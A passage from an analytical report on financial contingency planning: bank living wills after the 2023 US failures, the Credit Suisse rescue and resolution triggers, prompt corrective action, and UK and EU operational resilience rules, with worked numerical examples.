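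The First Republic case seems to support mandated plans. The bank had filed three, and people in both divisions had access to the latest. The FDIC sold the bank on the day it closed, with no bridge bank and no systemic risk exception. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits and reopened the branches that morning.

But First Republic was also known to be in trouble for seven weeks before it failed. The Board had approved a resolution for it on 12 March, expecting to use a bridge bank. The bank survived that long because it borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and because eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it. In an interview reported in American Banker's *FDIC's Hill: Agency should have tried harder to sell Silicon Valley Bank*, Hill attributed much of the better outcome to this extra time, and some of it to the lessons of SVB. FDIC staff also guided the sale with a plan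 they had prepared themselves, in a format from the older division, rather than the one First Republic had filed. They had no time to prepare such a plan for SVB or Signature.

First Republic wrote three living wills but did not change the business that ruined it. It kept funding long-term home loans largely with uninsured deposits as interest rates rose. An IDI plan is not strictly meant to prevent this. Still, a bank funded that way would be hard to sell intact, and a binding plan might have led First Republic to change.

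### Can any bank's plan survive a one-day run?

The opposite reading of the 2023 failures is that a plan for selling a bank is useless when there is no time to sell it. The FDIC could not market SVB before it failed. Even if SVB's plan had listed ten likely buyers, none could have examined a $209 billion bank overnight.

SVB's emergency plan for raising cash also failed. In 2022 the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and when the run came it lacked the collateral arrangements it needed. This is as much an argument for rehearsal as against planning, since a bank can set up such arrangements months in advance. But rehearsal might not have saved SVB, which needed about $100 billion by the next morning.

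SVB's British subsidiary shows that a bank can still be sold quickly after a one-day run. It lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on 10 March. The Bank of England had planned to put it into insolvency if it failed, and announced that it would do so unless it received significant new information. Buyers came forward, and on Monday 13 March the Bank used its legal powers to transfer the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The authorities were able to change strategy over the weekend because they had prepared several options at once. The subsidiary had only £11.6 billion in assets, so buying it was much less risky than buying its parent.

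A fast failure can make a chosen strategy irrelevant in an afternoon, as happened to the FDIC's expectation of a liquidation. A list of essential employees, a map of computer systems or a template for a bridge bank is still useful the next day, and the FDIC ran the bridge banks for one and two weeks. Nearly all the preparation that helped in March 2023 was of this second kind, though the FDIC had done most of it itself.

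### Why three cases cannot settle the question

The bank with the most planning experience also had the most time before it failed, so either advantage could explain why its sale went more smoothly. A bank that failed in a day with a well-reviewed plan, or one that took months to fail with no plan, would help to separate these explanations, but there was neither in 2023.

SVB and Signature make a closer comparison, because both failed within days. Signature had no plan on file, yet its failure cost the insurance fund a much smaller share of the bank's assets, and the FDIC sold it a week sooner. This does not show that SVB's plan did harm, because the banks differed in size, in what they owned and in how much of their funding was uninsured. The FDIC had also studied Signature in the November exercise and in a prototype for its new internal plans, so in some respects Signature was the bank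 it had studied most.

The cases are not independent either, because SVB's failure set off the runs at the other two, and by May both the FDIC and potential buyers had learned from it. The guarantee also makes them harder to compare, because the government made sure that uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature lost nothing. If the FDIC had stuck to the cheapest method, uninsured depositors' losses and delays would have been some measure of how well each failure had been planned.

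## The decision to use a plan: Credit Suisse and the problem of triggers

The FDIC had barely begun to review SVB's plan when the bank failed, but authorities in several countries had spent about a decade preparing for the failure of Credit Suisse, the smaller of Switzerland's two global banks. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, rated Credit Suisse's recovery plan, Swiss emergency plan and resolvability as satisfactory for 2022. On Sunday 19 March 2023 FINMA had the documents for a resolution ready to sign. The Swiss government instead used emergency law to arrange a takeover by UBS, the country's largest bank.

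### Healthy ratios, departing customers

Credit Suisse lost its customers' trust over several years. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) blames repeated scandals, fines and new strategies that the bank never consistently carried out. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA made 108 on-site inspections and listed 382 faults for the bank to fix, 113 of them high-risk or critical. By the end of 2022 the bank's market value was 11 billion Swiss francs (CHF), a quarter of its book value.

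The regulatory ratios contained no such warning. In September 2022 the bank held CHF 230 billion of assets it could quickly turn into cash. According to the Financial Stability Board, that was 180% of the requirement. The requirement is meant to cover 30 days of stress, so it allowed for outflows of about CHF 128 billion, or CHF 4.3 billion a day. In the first half of October, amid rumours on social media that the bank was insolvent, withdrawals reached CHF 12–15 billion a day, about three times that rate. Credit Suisse survived that run without borrowing from the central bank.

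A second run began in March 2023, after SVB's failure, a delay to Credit Suisse's annual report and a large shareholder's refusal to invest more. On Wednesday 15 March, Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for up to CHF 50 billion. That evening the central bank and FINMA publicly confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

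### A recovery plan that the bank could not carry out

The bank's own recovery plan was the first line of defence. FINMA had approved it in 2022 while asking for improvements. FINMA (2023) acknowledged that the bank could not carry out some of the measures as planned during the crisis, and the regulator had to press it for alternatives that went beyond the plan.

Selling a foreign subsidiary is an obvious recovery measure, but Swiss capital rules made it painful. Suppose a parent bank has a foreign subsidiary that it values at 100 and 500 of other risk-weighted assets. In a simplified version of the rules, shareholders' money has to cover only half of the subsidiary's value. If the parent has capital of 100, it subtracts 50 for the subsidiary and divides the remaining 50 by 500, which gives a capital ratio of 10%.

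The parent then looks for a buyer and learns that the subsidiary is worth only 70. It must write off 30, which reduces its capital to 70. It then subtracts half of the subsidiary's new value, 35, and its ratio falls to 7%. A sale can take months to complete, so the bank has to report a weaker ratio in the middle of a crisis because it tried to follow its plan.

If the rules had required capital to cover the whole subsidiary, the parent would have needed capital of 150 to report 10%. After the write-off it would have had 120, less 70 for the subsidiary, so the ratio would still have been 10%. According to the Swiss Federal Council's statement *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (April 2026), the gap in the rules contributed significantly to Credit Suisse's inability to recover without help. FINMA had approved a recovery plan whose measures depended on capital that the rules did not require the parent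 to hold.

### The options on 19 March

FINMA's report describes four options for that weekend. The losses would have fallen on different people in each.

| Option | Who would bear the losses | Why the authorities chose or rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by UBS | Holders of CHF 16 billion of "AT1" bonds lost everything; shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion; the state guaranteed some later losses | Chosen as the quickest way to restore confidence |
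| Resolution by FINMA | Shareholders and AT1 holders would have lost everything; other bail-in bonds would have become shares | Nobody had tried it on a bank of this size, and markets were already nervous |
| Nationalisation | The state would have taken on all the bank's risks; AT1 holders would have lost everything | Too much risk for taxpayers |
| Bankruptcy of the group | Shareholders and the group's creditors | Considerable damage to the Swiss economy, even if the emergency plan worked |

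AT1 bonds ("additional tier 1") are a class of debt that absorbs losses before a bank's ordinary bail-in bonds do.

Resolution would have raised the group's capital by about CHF 73 billion. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with new leadership and capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the usual level at large international banks. To prepare for resolution, FINMA had valued the bank twice, in November 2022 and March 2023, and had found no retail investors among the known holders of its bail-in bonds. On Saturday it sent the near-final documents to its foreign counterparts, who confirmed they were ready to support the resolution.

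The takeover needed much improvisation. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. The central bank offered two new credit lines of up to CHF 100 billion each, one of them with a government guarantee. The state also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets after UBS bore the first CHF 5 billion. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, so the state never paid out on either.

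### The reasons against resolution

The Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry were most worried about contagion. Resolution would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into shares a week after SVB's failure, and investors might have dumped the bonds of other banks. An expert group that reported to the finance ministry in 2023 found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed thought this risk was considerably less serious. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors that July, and most had expected a resolution in which bondholders took losses. Those interviews took place after markets had calmed down, when it was easier to discount the risk of a panic.

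The takeover also unsettled investors, because shareholders kept CHF 3 billion while holders of AT1 bonds got nothing. In a resolution, shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Authorities in the UK, the European Union and Hong Kong issued statements to reassure the AT1 market.

US securities law was a second worry. US investors held a significant part of the bail-in bonds, and US law treats converting a bond into shares as a sale of securities. Credit Suisse would have had to register the new shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have relied on its lawyers' opinion that it qualified. It would also have had to give investors accurate accounts showing the effect of the bail-in, which SEC staff thought would be hard to compile in a weekend. FINMA expected its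 solution to comply with the law and was prepared to go ahead, but accepted that it might have had to settle some questions afterwards. Lawsuits were therefore a real risk.

Third, a bail-in gives a bank capital but no cash, and depositors were withdrawing cash. Many countries have a public liquidity backstop, a government-guaranteed credit line from the central bank for a bank in resolution. Switzerland had only a draft law for one, but the government created the backstop by decree that weekend and would have done the same for a resolution. The lack of a law made both the takeover and a resolution more awkward, so it cannot explain the choice between them.

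FINMA's strongest argument was that a failed takeover would have left the bail-in bonds available to protect other creditors, whereas a failed resolution would already have used them up, leaving only bankruptcy. The Swiss emergency plan, the fallback for bankruptcy, covered deposits, lending and payments in Switzerland but was not designed to rescue the bank's foreign business or its private banking for wealthy clients.

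That is a good reason to try a takeover first, but it would apply to almost any failing bank with a willing buyer. The objection that resolution was untested at this scale is just as general, because every authority can raise it until one of them resolves a bank that large. FINMA regards resolution as a last resort in any case. A government that has promised to impose losses on creditors will usually find a reason of this kind to do something else, which is the time-inconsistency problem.

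The authorities had also prepared only one form of resolution. FINMA could have sold the bank to UBS within a resolution, which would have wiped out the shareholders, as the usual order of losses requires. But it had not planned to use this power, which Swiss lawmakers had designed mainly for smaller domestic banks. The Financial Stability Board concluded that authorities should be ready to use several tools, alone or together. The Bank of England's handling of SVB's British subsidiary, the weekend before the UBS takeover, had shown the value of having that choice, though with a far smaller bank.

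### What the preparation achieved

The Financial Stability Board concluded that resolution remained workable after Credit Suisse. It found that planning had given the Swiss authorities a real alternative, and that the bank's earlier work on its legal structure, valuations and liquidity reporting had helped in the rescue. FINMA at first needed seven to ten days' notice to carry out a resolution, but by March it needed five. The Board had a stake in this conclusion because it wrote the international standard that Credit Suisse tested. However, the foreign authorities were ready to go ahead, which independently supports the conclusion.

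Some of the preparation was used directly in the takeover. From April 2022 FINMA urged the bank to plan emergency measures, and after the October run it required Credit Suisse to set up a virtual data room and plan a sale of the whole group under stress. The government could introduce the liquidity backstop within days because officials had spent months working out its scope and mechanics. As in the American failures, the authorities' own preparations seem to have helped more than the plan the bank had written.

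The bank had also moved its essential Swiss business into a subsidiary with its own banking licence, a costly step meant to make it resolvable. The planning therefore changed at least the structure of Credit Suisse before the crisis, but it did not determine what the authorities did when the bank failed.

The Swiss parliament's inquiry, which reported in December 2024, held Credit Suisse's management responsible for the failure and credited the authorities with averting a global financial crisis. It also criticised FINMA for easing the parent bank's capital requirements and the government for its slow work on the liquidity backstop. FINMA disputes the first criticism, saying that a 2013 rule obliged it to grant the relief. If the inquiry is right, FINMA weakened the recovery plan it later approved.

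### Where triggers come from

Swiss law allowed but did not require FINMA to start a resolution if it had good reason to fear that a bank was insolvent or had serious liquidity problems, or if the bank missed a deadline for restoring its capital. In practice, the deadline for a decision was the opening of Asian markets on Monday morning. FINMA has said that it would have ordered the resolution if UBS and Credit Suisse had not agreed by then.

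Contingency plans often contain formal triggers, such as the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks. EU law requires a bank's recovery plan to include indicators, such as a minimum capital ratio or a limit on deposit outflows, that show when the bank should consider using the plan. A bank that crosses one must decide whether to act and tell its supervisor what it decided. It may also act before it has crossed any indicator.

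The AT1 bonds had a stronger trigger, written into their contracts, but someone still had to judge whether it had been met. The bank had to write the bonds off if its capital fell below a set level or if it needed extraordinary public support to survive. Its capital never came close to that level, so FINMA relied on the second condition for the write-off, which wiped out CHF 16 billion of debt in a day. After years of dispute, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court held in October 2025 that the conditions had not been met, and FINMA appealed.

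### Prompt corrective action

The best-known automatic triggers in banking are in US law. In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the version in force during the 2008 crisis, based on the leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets). Banks also had to pass tests based on risk-weighted assets.

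| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and the regulator limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by forcing the bank to raise capital or replace managers |
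| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, counting only tangible equity | The regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Capital is a slow indicator, because a bank's accounts record losses some time after its loans go bad. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 6, and its loans to property developers have just lost 8 of their value. The bank is insolvent by 2. But if it recognises the loss at 2 a quarter, after three months it reports capital of 4 on assets of 98, a ratio of 4.1%, and still counts as adequately capitalised. Three months later it reports 2 on 96, or 2.1%, and has skipped a whole category. The ratio therefore doesn't show the regulator that the bank is in serious trouble until six months after it became insolvent.

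Much the same happened from 2008. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rules had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund. More than 300 insured banks had failed since 2008, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion. It also found that other measures, such as loan quality and liquidity, helped to predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers.

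*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, found that regulators had followed the law's capital rules and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly, but the losses were still large. Examiners had often identified the underlying problems before a bank's capital category dropped. Regulators had used other enforcement powers before banks became undercapitalised, but generally after the banks' finances had started to decline. The law also let regulators act on poor management and bad loans whatever a bank's capital, but they seldom used that power.

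The rules therefore seem to have worked at the very end, when they left regulators little choice, but regulators still delayed in the earlier stages, when they had to use their judgment. Neither evaluation could observe how the crisis would have gone without the rules, and the losses might have been larger. Many sensible triggers would also have failed in a sudden collapse in property prices.

### Automatic triggers or judgment

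An earlier trigger would catch more failing banks, but it would also flag many healthy ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, and a sensitive indicator flags 90% of the failing banks and 10% of the rest. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 healthy banks, so about 84% of its alarms are false. A stricter cutoff might flag half of the failing banks and 1% of the rest. It would raise about 20 alarms, half of them correct, but miss 10 failures.

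No regulator could order a bail-in based on an alarm that is wrong five times out of six. Creditors would sue, and the order would ruin banks that could have recovered. Indicators reliable enough for people to accept as grounds for closing a bank tend to come too late. The action a trigger prompts therefore has to depend on how accurate the trigger is. An early alarm can justify an inspection or a test of the bank's data room, but closure needs stronger evidence.

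Credit Suisse would have set off different triggers at very different times. Its capital ratio never fell far enough to require action, and its liquidity ratio was comfortable months before its collapse. The cost of insuring its debt, however, rose well above that of comparable banks in 2022 and stayed there, so a trigger based on market prices would have fired early enough to be useful. But investors also panic over sound banks, and a published market trigger gives them a reason to sell as a bank approaches it, which pushes the price closer to the trigger.

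Discretion also has drawbacks. Managers rarely want to admit that their bank needs its recovery plan, since the news may start the run they fear. Supervisors who have approved the plan may hope the bank will improve within another quarter. FINMA did not ignore Credit Suisse, and it says it reached the limits of its legal powers. But it has an interest in blaming the law, and the bank still had no buyer when the second run began.

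A reasonable compromise is to require the board to make a decision without prescribing what it must be. When a bank crosses an indicator, its board has to decide by a fixed date whether to act, and explain in writing to the supervisor if it does nothing. This is roughly the EU's approach to recovery plans. The written record makes delay harder to excuse afterwards, although a board can prepare its justification in advance. The compromise also depends on the bank having options it can use. A trigger would not have helped Credit Suisse to sell a subsidiary if preparing the sale damaged the parent's capital.

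### Swiss reform in late 2026

Switzerland has responded with more capital and wider powers for its regulator, rather than automatic triggers. Both chambers of parliament have adopted all the motions from the inquiry, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament backs proposals for more oversight over big banks*. In the most disputed reform, the Federal Council proposed in April 2026 that large banks' capital should cover the full value of their foreign subsidiaries, up from about half, with seven years to comply. It estimated that UBS's parent bank would need about $20 billion more capital in all, although the shortfall would have been only about $9 billion if the rules had applied from January 2026.

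The upper house, the Council of States, voted 29 to 16 in September for 90% cover (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). On 24 November a committee of the lower house, the National Council, backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12. UBS expects to need about $16 billion of extra capital as a result (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026). The banking lobby attacked the committee's decision the same day and appealed to the full chamber (*Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council*, 2026).

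In the earlier example, 90% cover prevents most of the fall in the parent's capital ratio, although the Federal Council had called partial cover ineffective. The parent would need capital of 140 to report a ratio of 10%. If the subsidiary's value then fell from 100 to 70, the ratio would be 9.4%, compared with 7% under half cover. The change would make at least one kind of recovery measure easier to use, whatever the bank's plan contains.

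The rest of the package is at an earlier stage. The Swiss Federal Council opened a consultation on it in August, which ended on 19 November (*Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026, the second statement under that title). The government wants stricter and more precise requirements for recovery and resolution plans, and more workable alternatives for resolution. FINMA could step in earlier, where risks are apparent, and fine banks. FINMA (2026) supports the proposals and says it decided at the beginning of 2022, more than a year before Credit Suisse failed, to seek new powers. The bankers' association warns that such powers could turn FINMA into a "super-authority", according to WealthBriefingAsia's *Regulation Proposals Fail To Calm Swiss Banks' Worries*.

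Early intervention would still depend on FINMA's willingness to use it, and the American evaluations give some reason to doubt that it would. The liquidity proposals leave less to judgment. Large banks would have to prepare a minimum amount of collateral that they could transfer to a central bank in a crisis, and supervisors could check in ordinary times that they had done so. The Swiss National Bank (2026) welcomed this, and the bankers also support better access to central bank cash.

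The public liquidity backstop has moved more slowly. In November 2023 a committee of the Council of States suspended work on putting it into ordinary law until the government had reviewed the wider rules, according to The Swiss Times' *Commission for state liquidity protection of large banks* (2023). In 2026 the Swiss Bankers Association was still calling for the change. Until parliament passes it, the government may again need an emergency decree to supply the cash if it wants to resolve UBS.

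## Measurable limits: operational resilience in UK finance

Regulators set the capital and liquidity ratios that serve as triggers in banking. Under the UK's operational resilience rules, each firm chooses its own limits, such as 24 hours without payments, and must be able to stay within them. Service outages are far more common than bank failures, so a firm can find out in ordinary times whether its plan works. That should make these plans the easiest of the four kinds to check.

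### From a service to a number

The rules date from the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) and took effect in March 2022. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the relevant chapter of its rulebook, takes a firm through the following steps:

1. The firm lists its important business services and treats each one separately, so that making a payment and withdrawing cash count as two services. It considers how vulnerable its customers are, how urgently they need the service and whether they could get it elsewhere.
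2. It sets an impact tolerance for each service, allowing for the busiest times of the day and year.
3. It maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, including those of its suppliers.
4. It tests whether it could stay within each tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, such as corrupted data, the loss of key staff or the failure of a supplier. A test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems.
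5. It fixes the weaknesses that tests and real disruptions reveal, then tests again.
6. It records its choices, its reasons, the known weaknesses and the planned repairs in the self-assessment, which the board approves. It keeps each version for at least six years.

A firm must review its services, tolerances and maps at least once a year. The FCA can ask for the self-assessment, and if it still disagrees with the firm after discussion, it can order specific changes. It also expects firms to report any missed tolerance. A firm should generally not rush to restore a service if that would do more harm, for example by restarting payments from corrupted records.

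### A 24-hour limit and a 36-hour supplier

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 payments an hour and sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption, because after a day without payments its customers would start to miss rent and wages. An outside supplier runs the payments system. While mapping the service, the firm learns that the supplier would need 36 hours to recover from a serious cyber attack.

The gap is 30 hours, although it looks like 12, because 360,000 payments pile up during the outage and still have to be cleared. If the restored system can process 30,000 an hour while 10,000 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 20,000 an hour and takes another 18 hours to clear. The service is back to normal 54 hours after the outage began.

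The firm can use the same arithmetic to work out how fast the supplier would have to be. If payments arrive at a rate of *a* an hour, the system can process *c* an hour and the outage lasts *T* hours, the backlog is *aT* and takes *aT*/(*c* − *a*) hours to clear. The whole disruption lasts

*T* + *aT*/(*c* − *a*) = *cT*/(*c* − *a*).

With these numbers, the disruption lasts 1.5*T*, so the supplier must recover within 16 hours to keep it under 24. On a payday with twice as many payments, it lasts 3*T* and the supplier has only 8 hours. This is why, as the FCA noted in its May 2024 review, firms commonly plan to restore their systems well before the tolerance runs out.

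Faster processing alone cannot close the gap, because the supplier's outage is already longer than the tolerance. The firm could pay the supplier for a standby system that takes over within a few hours, or change supplier. Until then it needs a response plan for meeting the most urgent needs while the main system is down, such as sending wages through another bank. The board has to fund this work, and the self-assessment must justify how long the repair will take.

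Suppose the standby costs £2 million a year and such an attack happens once in 20 years. If an attack would cost the firm £10 million, its average loss is only £500,000 a year, so the firm would not buy the standby by choice. If customers would lose another £50 million, the combined average loss is £3 million a year, and the standby is worth buying. If the firm bought it because of the rules, it would have a plan that binds.

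But the firm could raise the tolerance to 72 hours, take the service off its list or decide that the attack is implausible. Any of these would close the gap on paper at almost no cost. The firm would have to justify its choice in writing, but because the FCA does not define intolerable harm, the regulator would have to challenge weak reasoning one firm at a time.

### What the FCA found in 2024 and 2026

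In the May 2024 review, ten months before the deadline for full compliance, the FCA found that a few firms had left services off their lists because competitors could serve the customers during an outage. That reasoning fails if the competitors depend on the same supplier. Tolerances varied widely, and firms gave little explanation of when harm would become intolerable. Most tolerances measured only time, although the value of delayed payments or the type of customer could matter as much. Firms had done little to test their response plans and relied mainly on recovering in time.

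By March 2026, the FCA could point to costly investments by firms in data vaults (isolated copies of essential records), back-ups that an attacker cannot alter, and standby data centres. It understood that preparing for the rules had "compelled many firms to rethink their own resilience". These investments are the best evidence that the rules change what firms do, although some firms might have made them anyway as cyber attacks grew more frequent.

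In the same review, the FCA acknowledged that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. The rules had required them to be able to do so since 31 March 2025. The FCA encouraged firms to keep fixing weaknesses and to work together. Its admission is more credible than its praise, because a regulator gains nothing by reporting that firms cannot yet meet its rules.

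Some self-assessments looked like paper compliance. According to the law firm Covington, some firms said they could recover from any scenario but gave no evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. The FCA questioned how their boards could have had enough assurance to approve such a statement. Other firms reported few or no weaknesses without giving enough information to show that they had looked properly, and some documents were too general for directors to judge the remaining risk.

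Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, adds that firms had mainly mapped their technology and paid less attention to staff, buildings and suppliers. Some firms also showed little sign of having tested how they would reach customers if their usual channels failed, as they might in a cyber attack. The findings refer to "some firms" without giving numbers, so they do not show how common these faults are.

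### TSB, before the rules

Regulators most often cite the case of TSB, which had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still rented Lloyds' computer systems. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform built and run by a technology company in its Spanish parent group. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately. The Bank of England reported that the failure affected all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and that TSB did not return to normal until December.

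TSB already had something close to an impact tolerance. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, TSB had judged that losing its critical suppliers' services for more than 24 hours would materially harm its business. This limit made little difference, because TSB had not properly tested whether it and its supplier could recover from a failure on that scale. It also could not go back to the old system after the move.

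A 972-page memo recommended going ahead and included a statement from each business function that it was ready. The supplier had also written that it was confident, but the PRA found that its letter was partly a statement of good intentions and expectations.

The new platform had two data centres designed to run together, so customers could still use the main systems if one centre failed. TSB had planned to test both. A few weeks before the move, its technology staff accepted the supplier's proposal to test only one. They decided this informally, without recording it or referring it upwards. After the move, errors in the two-centre set-up cut off customers using the app or internet banking.

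The current rules require a firm to test the failure of a supplier and record any weakness for the board, which might have helped TSB. But TSB's board was already receiving a lot of material, and the PRA noted that the new framework brought together long-standing requirements, some of which TSB had broken. The extra duty would have helped only if someone had noticed that the bank had dropped an important test.

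In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. TSB had also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (PRA's *Final Notice*, 2023). According to the Bank of England, Abarca had assured the board that the supplier was ready without adequately considering whether to investigate further. His fine may deter other executives more than the fine on TSB, because it fell on someone who could have checked the supplier's assurances.

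### Praise after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. In *CrowdStrike outage*, the FCA reported that financial firms were affected to varying degrees but that harm to consumers was minimal. It partly credited its own rules, writing that firms that had mapped their services could restore the most important ones first, and that firms that had tested their communications could respond to customers quickly.

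This is plausible but weak evidence. The FCA wrote the rules, and it drew these lessons from conversations with firms it supervises, eight months before they had to comply fully. Those firms had good reason to say the rules had helped. The FCA published no recovery times and did not measure how much faster firms with good maps recovered than firms with poor ones. Even if the firms with good maps did recover faster, they may simply have been better run.

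The FCA could also have read almost any outcome as support for its rules. It credited the firms' preparation when little harm followed, but if customers had lost access to their money for a week, it could have said the outage showed why firms needed to comply. The account does include one result unfavourable to the firms, whose reports to the FCA varied widely in timing and completeness.

### What banks told Parliament

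On 31 January 2025, payday for many people, a software fault slowed the mainframe behind Barclays' accounts and payments. The House of Commons Treasury Committee then asked nine banks and building societies for their outage records. The nine had 158 failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. The total leaves out the Barclays outage and another at Lloyds in late February. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, lists problems at suppliers and planned changes to systems as the two most common causes.

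These are the best public figures, but they say little about the rules. They end just before the compliance deadline, so they provide at most a baseline. Nor do they show whether any bank exceeded a tolerance. Barclays (2025) gave the committee its record for the two years before the January outage, without stating its tolerances. It listed 15 incidents that directly affected the app, cards, telephone lines or other channels, for a total of 93 hours. The number that count as breaches depends on the tolerance:

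| If Barclays had set the same tolerance for every service | Incidents that lasted longer, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 |
| 12 hours | 3 |
| 4 hours | 8 |

Barclays could therefore have had a perfect record or a poor one, depending on a number that it chose and the public cannot see.

The January outage began at about 9.48 a.m. on a Friday. The app and online banking were back by 1.30 a.m. on Saturday, less than 16 hours later. At 8 a.m. customers again had trouble logging in and paying, and Barclays had largely fixed these problems by midday, more than 26 hours after the start. The outage would have stayed within a 24-hour tolerance if measured to 1.30 a.m., but exceeded it if measured to midday.

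On the Friday, 56% of the payments customers attempted online or in the app failed. Debit cards and cash machines worked for almost the whole outage, which shows why the rules treat each service separately. Vim Maru, the chief executive of Barclays UK, later told the committee that the outage had affected 12% of retail and business customers (Maru, 2025).

Barclays also listed 18 incidents that delayed or disrupted payments without directly affecting a channel. In one, in November 2023, a database error forced its payments system to switch to a back-up site, which did not automatically start processing live payments. Firms' spending on standby sites shows that they have changed something, but not that the sites will work.

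### Cloud outages and shared suppliers

In 2025, outages hit Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic. The FCA told firms to consider such events in their tests because they were severe but clearly plausible. That makes it harder for a firm to close a gap by ruling such an outage implausible.

A firm's map cannot show how many of its rivals depend on the same supplier. If ten payment firms each have a sound plan to switch to the same back-up provider, all ten plans may fail on the same day.

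Outages have continued since the deadline. Customers of several UK banks and banking apps had trouble with transfers and payments on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *UK Banking Customers Face Transfer and Payment Glitches* (2026). In August a fault left thousands of customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland unable to reach their accounts (IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Banking App Outage Frustrates UK Customers*, 2026). The rules assume that disruptions will happen, so these incidents do not prove that the rules have failed. But outsiders cannot tell whether the banks stayed within their tolerances without knowing what those tolerances are.

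### What incident reports will measure from 2027

The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) requires firms to report serious incidents in a standard format from 18 March 2027. Until now, many have told the FCA several days after detecting a problem. Under the new rules, firms must report as soon as practicable, and at most 24 hours after deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. Payment firms will keep their existing limit of four hours from detection.

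Banks, insurers and other larger or more sensitive firms will update their report as the incident develops and normally complete it within 30 working days of resolving the incident. Their form has up to 43 fields, and the final version must include data on the customers and transactions affected, according to the law firm TLT. They will also have to submit a register of their important suppliers every year.

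The FCA will then be able to compare how long similar firms take to recover and see whether a firm improves from year to year. By combining the reports with the register, it could find groups of firms likely to fail together. It could also check whether firms with strong self-assessments recover faster than firms with weak ones, a test that was missing after the CrowdStrike outage.

The reports will not directly show how often firms miss their impact tolerances. A firm must report an incident that it reasonably believes poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of firms or the financial system. Some firms asked the FCA to tie these thresholds to impact tolerances. It refused, partly because stolen data can hurt customers without interrupting any important service and partly because many firms have no impact tolerances. According to the guidance in *Operational Incident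 Reporting* (2026), the FCA still expects firms that have tolerances to report before they breach one. To find breaches, it would have to compare each incident's length with the tolerance in the firm's self-assessment.

The guidance also leaves out near misses, including incidents that a firm contained before they reached a threshold. The data will therefore include firms whose plans only half work but may omit those whose plans work very well. Reports may also rise in 2027 simply because firms report more consistently. The resilience rules will have been in full force for two years by then, so the FCA will have no earlier data in the same format to show what changed when the rules took effect.

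### Compulsory testing in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives firms less choice about testing than the UK rules do. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. At least every three years, firms that the authorities select must also undergo a simulated attack, in which testers use real attackers' methods to try to break into live systems. An authority then certifies that the test met the requirements. UK firms must test "on a regular basis" and after major changes, but they choose the type of test.

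A fixed testing schedule makes it harder for a firm to claim that it could recover from anything without having tried, as capability tests do in bank resolution. But a simulated attack mostly shows whether intruders can get in and whether staff notice them, so a firm could do well and still need three days to restore its payments. Firms also set recovery times under the EU law, but they do not have to base them on the point at which customers would suffer intolerable harm. A regulator could combine the UK's better standard for recovery times with the EU's stricter testing schedule.

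The EU's incident form, published in the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2025), also has a field for whether the firm activated its business continuity plan. Totals from that field would show how often firms activate their plans in real disruptions, but not whether the plans shortened the disruptions.

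## Testing what an institution can do, instead of judging what it wrote

Under the EU's resilience law, selected financial firms must let testers try to break into their live systems, however their documents describe their security. American bank regulators have argued for several years over whether living wills should likewise rely less on writing and more on demonstration. The dispute concerns the IDI plan, which the FDIC would draw on if the insured bank it covers failed.

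### A list of names, or the ability to produce one

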